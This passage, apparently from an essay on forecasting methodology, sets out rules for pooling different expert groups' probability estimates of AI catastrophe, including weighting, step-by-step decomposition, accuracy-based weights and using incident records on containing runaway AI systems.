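3. Summarise each group separately. Use the median for large surveys, where some answers are careless, but report the mean too. Replacing the machine-learning researchers' 5% and the safety leaders' 25% with those groups' means, 16.2% and 34%, would raise the pooled estimate from 8.35% to 13.4%.
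4. Give each field equal weight and take the arithmetic mean. Publish the median, the geometric mean of odds and each group's own estimate beside it.
5. Estimate the same event from three or four steps, giving most of the weight on each step to the field that knows it best. Each group should assume that the earlier steps have happened. Use performance weights only for steps that have at least ten test questions, and check them on questions that played no part in setting the weights.
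6. If the two results differ by more than about threefold, look for the step responsible and report both figures.

If the participants who prove most accurate on the 2022 tournament's AI questions for 2030 gave much higher or lower estimates of the danger than the rest, their estimates should count for more. Researchers could also measure how similar the fields' errors are by asking several fields the same questions. A correlation near zero between those errors would justify more weight for adjacent fields on every step, and a correlation above 0.7 would justify almost none.

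Records of real incidents could be informative sooner. If operators repeatedly took longer to contain runaway AI systems than security specialists had forecast, an aggregator should raise the estimate for that step and give the specialists less weight on it. An experiment could also give every group the same question and the same example odds for rare events. It might show that much of the gap between 0.4% and 25% comes from how people use small probabilities, in which case the choice between the three rules would matter much less.
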